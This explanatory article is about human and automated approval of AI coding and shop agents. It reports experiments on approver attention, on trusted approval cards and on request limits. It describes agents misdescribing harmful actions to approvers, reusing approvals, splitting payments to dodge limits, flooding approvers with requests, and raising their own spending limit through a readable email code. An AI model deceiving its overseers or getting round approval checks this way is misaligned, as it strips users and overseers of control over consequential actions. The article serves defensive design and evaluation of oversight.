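Anthropic suggests that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience, according to the text reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users tend to approve each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Intervening only when something looks wrong can work well for code edits but not for consequential actions, where the damage may be done before anyone interrupts.

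The figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so they don't prove that experience causes the change. People who are comfortable with automatic approval may be more likely to keep using the product.

### When researchers plant a dangerous request

A better way to measure attention is to show people a request they should refuse. Anthropic reported such an experiment in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

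Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automatic checker in Claude Code's auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. In 800 cases the checker blocked a command that the tester approved, and in 6 cases it allowed one that the tester refused. Both blocked the command in 137 cases, and both let it through in 110.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with habituation, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it assigned the timing of the commands at random, so testers who saw more prompts may also have differed in other ways.

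The testers worked in a special environment instead of on their own projects, and had little to lose from a mistake. A developer might be more careful with a live online shop. But the testers knew they were in a study, which may have made them more attentive than usual. They also answered prompts in the agent's own window, so the experiment didn't measure the error rate for fingerprint prompts.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that many approve actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of AI coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Some of these actions, such as reading a secret file or running a shell command, may leave no trace in the code the developer later checks.

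Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because they use agents more, which gives them more chances both to hear about incidents and to get tired of prompts. Knowing about incidents probably didn't make them careless, but the result gives little reason to expect that warning developers about past incidents will be enough to make them review actions closely.

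The researchers recruited survey participants through social media, referrals and a paid research platform, not by random sampling. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, very fast answers and other unreliable responses. The 61% describes this group and may not hold for developers in general.

People may also rely on an agent's explanation when they do read it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professionals to analyze data with an AI coding agent. For each of several decisions, they randomly chose which of two reasonable options the agent would favor. Participants followed the agent's preference on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. Still, if a prompt to approve a deployment includes the agent's argument for it,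 that argument could influence the developer.

### Simulated approvers and descriptions written by trusted code

Kodathala and colleagues measured how much it matters who writes the description in an approval request, comparing the agent's own description with a card that their gateway, Agent Step-Up, writes from the details of the action. All the approvers were either language models or simple computer models of a person, so the results can't show how often humans would notice a harmful request.

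The simulated approvers followed fixed rules. One compared every detail on the card with the user's task, which made it more reliable than any person. Another checked only the most prominent details and missed some differences at rates the researchers set, such as 20% for a change in the first part of an email address. A third approved 30% of requests without reading them, a fourth became more likely to approve as the number of prompts grew, and the last believed whatever the agent wrote.

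The main set of tests had 27,108 scripted trials across 28 scenarios. In four of the scenarios, the agent tried to use an existing approval for something else. This always succeeded when the approval wasn't linked to a specific action, and never succeeded against Agent Step-Up.

A separate set of tests used 609 combinations of an ordinary task and a harmful instruction from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. The agent always described the harmful action as the one the user wanted. When the approver saw only the agent's description, the harmful action succeeded in 54% of cases. With the trusted card and an approver that compared every detail, it succeeded in 3%. In that 3%, the gateway's policy allowed the action without asking an approver.

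This improvement disappeared when the simulated approver believed the agent, whose explanation appeared on the card labeled as untrusted. The harmful action again succeeded in 54% of cases. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. The researchers then gave similar requests to 15 language models from nine vendors, since some companies already use models as automatic approvers. Each model judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked somewhat suspicious.

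| Test | With the agent's description | With the trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that succeeded, approver compares every detail | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Harmful actions that succeeded, approver believes the agent | 0.54 | 0.54, or 0.05 without the agent's explanation |
| Harmful requests that language models refused | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Harmless requests that language models refused | 0 | 0.16 |

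Every language model did better with the card. In one test, the agent planned to send a report to the user's boss and secretly copy it to someone else. All 15 models approved the agent's description, which omitted the extra recipient, and all 15 refused when the card listed both addresses. Unlike the approver that believed the agent, the models made almost the same decisions whether or not the card included the agent's explanation.

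The card also made the models refuse 16% of the harmless requests, but the rate would probably be lower in real use. The researchers had replaced the contents of messages with placeholders such as "report placeholder", and the models gave the placeholder as the reason for 88 of the 103 mistaken refusals. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%. The placeholders don't explain the improvement on harmful requests, because the models would still have caught 92% of them if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

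These results support writing the prompt's text from the action itself, as the per-user process does in the design for the tax fix. The amount of detail on the card also matters. In another test, the approver checked the prominent details and the agent described its actions honestly. Harmful actions got through in 20% of cases when the card showed only the payee and amount, and in 6% with the full card.

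### Too many requests

An agent that sends many requests gives the approver many chances to make a mistake. If the approver wrongly accepts each harmful request with probability *p*, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in *n* requests is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An approver who mistakenly approves 20% of harmful requests has a 49% chance of approving at least one out of three, and a more than 99% chance of approving at least one out of 30. If the error rate is 1%, those chances are 3% and 26%.

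Agent Step-Up limits repeated approval requests by allowing one open request per session and blocking an agent after three refusals. These limits reduced the success rate of sending many requests from 100% to between 45% and 60% against the simulated approver that checked only prominent details. Software for building agents may offer less protection. Kodathala and colleagues could test seven approval mechanisms for a limit on the number of requests within a run, and none had one.

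Limits on repeated requests help most when the approver usually reads each request. Someone who approves as readily as the testers in Anthropic's experiment would probably accept the first harmful request, before any limit applied.

### Did a second device help?

Kodathala and colleagues also tested a version that shows the trusted card on the computer where the agent runs, without a phone or a signature. It performed the same as the phone version in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and simulated approver, and in every AgentDojo test. The researchers concluded that the second device added nothing measurable.

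The three differences came from an "allow similar" option that only the phone version offered. In the scenario where an agent tried to extend its permission to a new recipient, the option lowered the success rate from 0.20 to 0.00 for the approver that checked prominent details. It raised the rate from 0.30 to 0.70 for the careless approver, because one approval also covered later actions.

This result is consistent with the proof by Breckenridge and colleagues that secure approval requires a trusted entity outside the agent's control, because the two studies assume different levels of compromise. In the experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, the agent was malicious but never controlled the computer's display, so the card on the computer was as reliable as the one on the phone. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the agent controls everything the computer shows and sends, so a card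 on its screen could be false. Their proof still doesn't require a second device, because the trusted entity can be secure hardware attached to the same computer.

A separate channel provides no protection if the agent can reach it. Breckenridge and colleagues tested agents built on ten models, with 50 runs per model in each of three settings. In one setting, an agent could raise its own spending limit because the confirmation code went to an email account it could read. This worked at least once with seven of the ten models, without the agents taking over the computer. None of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models. A code texted to a phone would have the same weakness if the phone copied its messages to the laptop.

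For the shop, a phone is worth the extra effort mainly if the agent might take over the laptop.

### How often to ask

Habituation and repeated requests are both reasons to ask approvers less often. Kodathala and colleagues tested this by simulating an approver who became more likely to approve after each prompt in a ten-task session.

| When the system asked | Harmful actions that succeeded |
|---|---|
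| For every action | 0.35 |
| Only for amounts and new payees | 0.31 |
| Never | 0.62 |

Asking selectively gave a slightly better result than asking about every action. Most of its failures, 0.25 of the 0.31 total, came from actions that didn't trigger a prompt, and only 0.06 came from actions the approver saw and allowed. The ranking changed when the researchers assumed a different rate of fatigue, so the results don't establish which policy is best. They do show the main drawback of fewer prompts, which is that a harmful action may go through without anybody seeing it.

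An automatic checker can cover some of those actions. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for different kinds of work.

Automatic checks also make mistakes. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that constant confirmation isn't safe but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A fingerprint prompt for the specific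 action would address that problem, provided the developer reads it.

Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to production systems. This is consistent with letting the agent run tests freely, having an automatic checker review ordinary commands, and requiring a person to approve production deployments, refunds and the release of important passwords. The shop could also reduce the number of approvals needed by making more actions reversible. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, more than half of the answers about what would justify giving agents more freedom were about making their actions limited, visible or reversible.

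Rules for skipping prompts need to account for the total effect of several actions. If refunds below 50 euros require no approval, an agent could issue a hundred of them. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, every attempt to split a large payment into small ones succeeded unless there was a limit on the total, which stopped them all. Their default policy requires another confirmation after five actions that change something, or after 200 dollars in total, within ten minutes.

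The shop could check whether its developers still read the remaining prompts by sending test requests that they should refuse, such as a deployment of the wrong version to a server that doesn't exist. The share of developers who approve a test request would measure their attention better than the overall approval rate. The tests should be rare, because each one adds to the prompts developers have to read.
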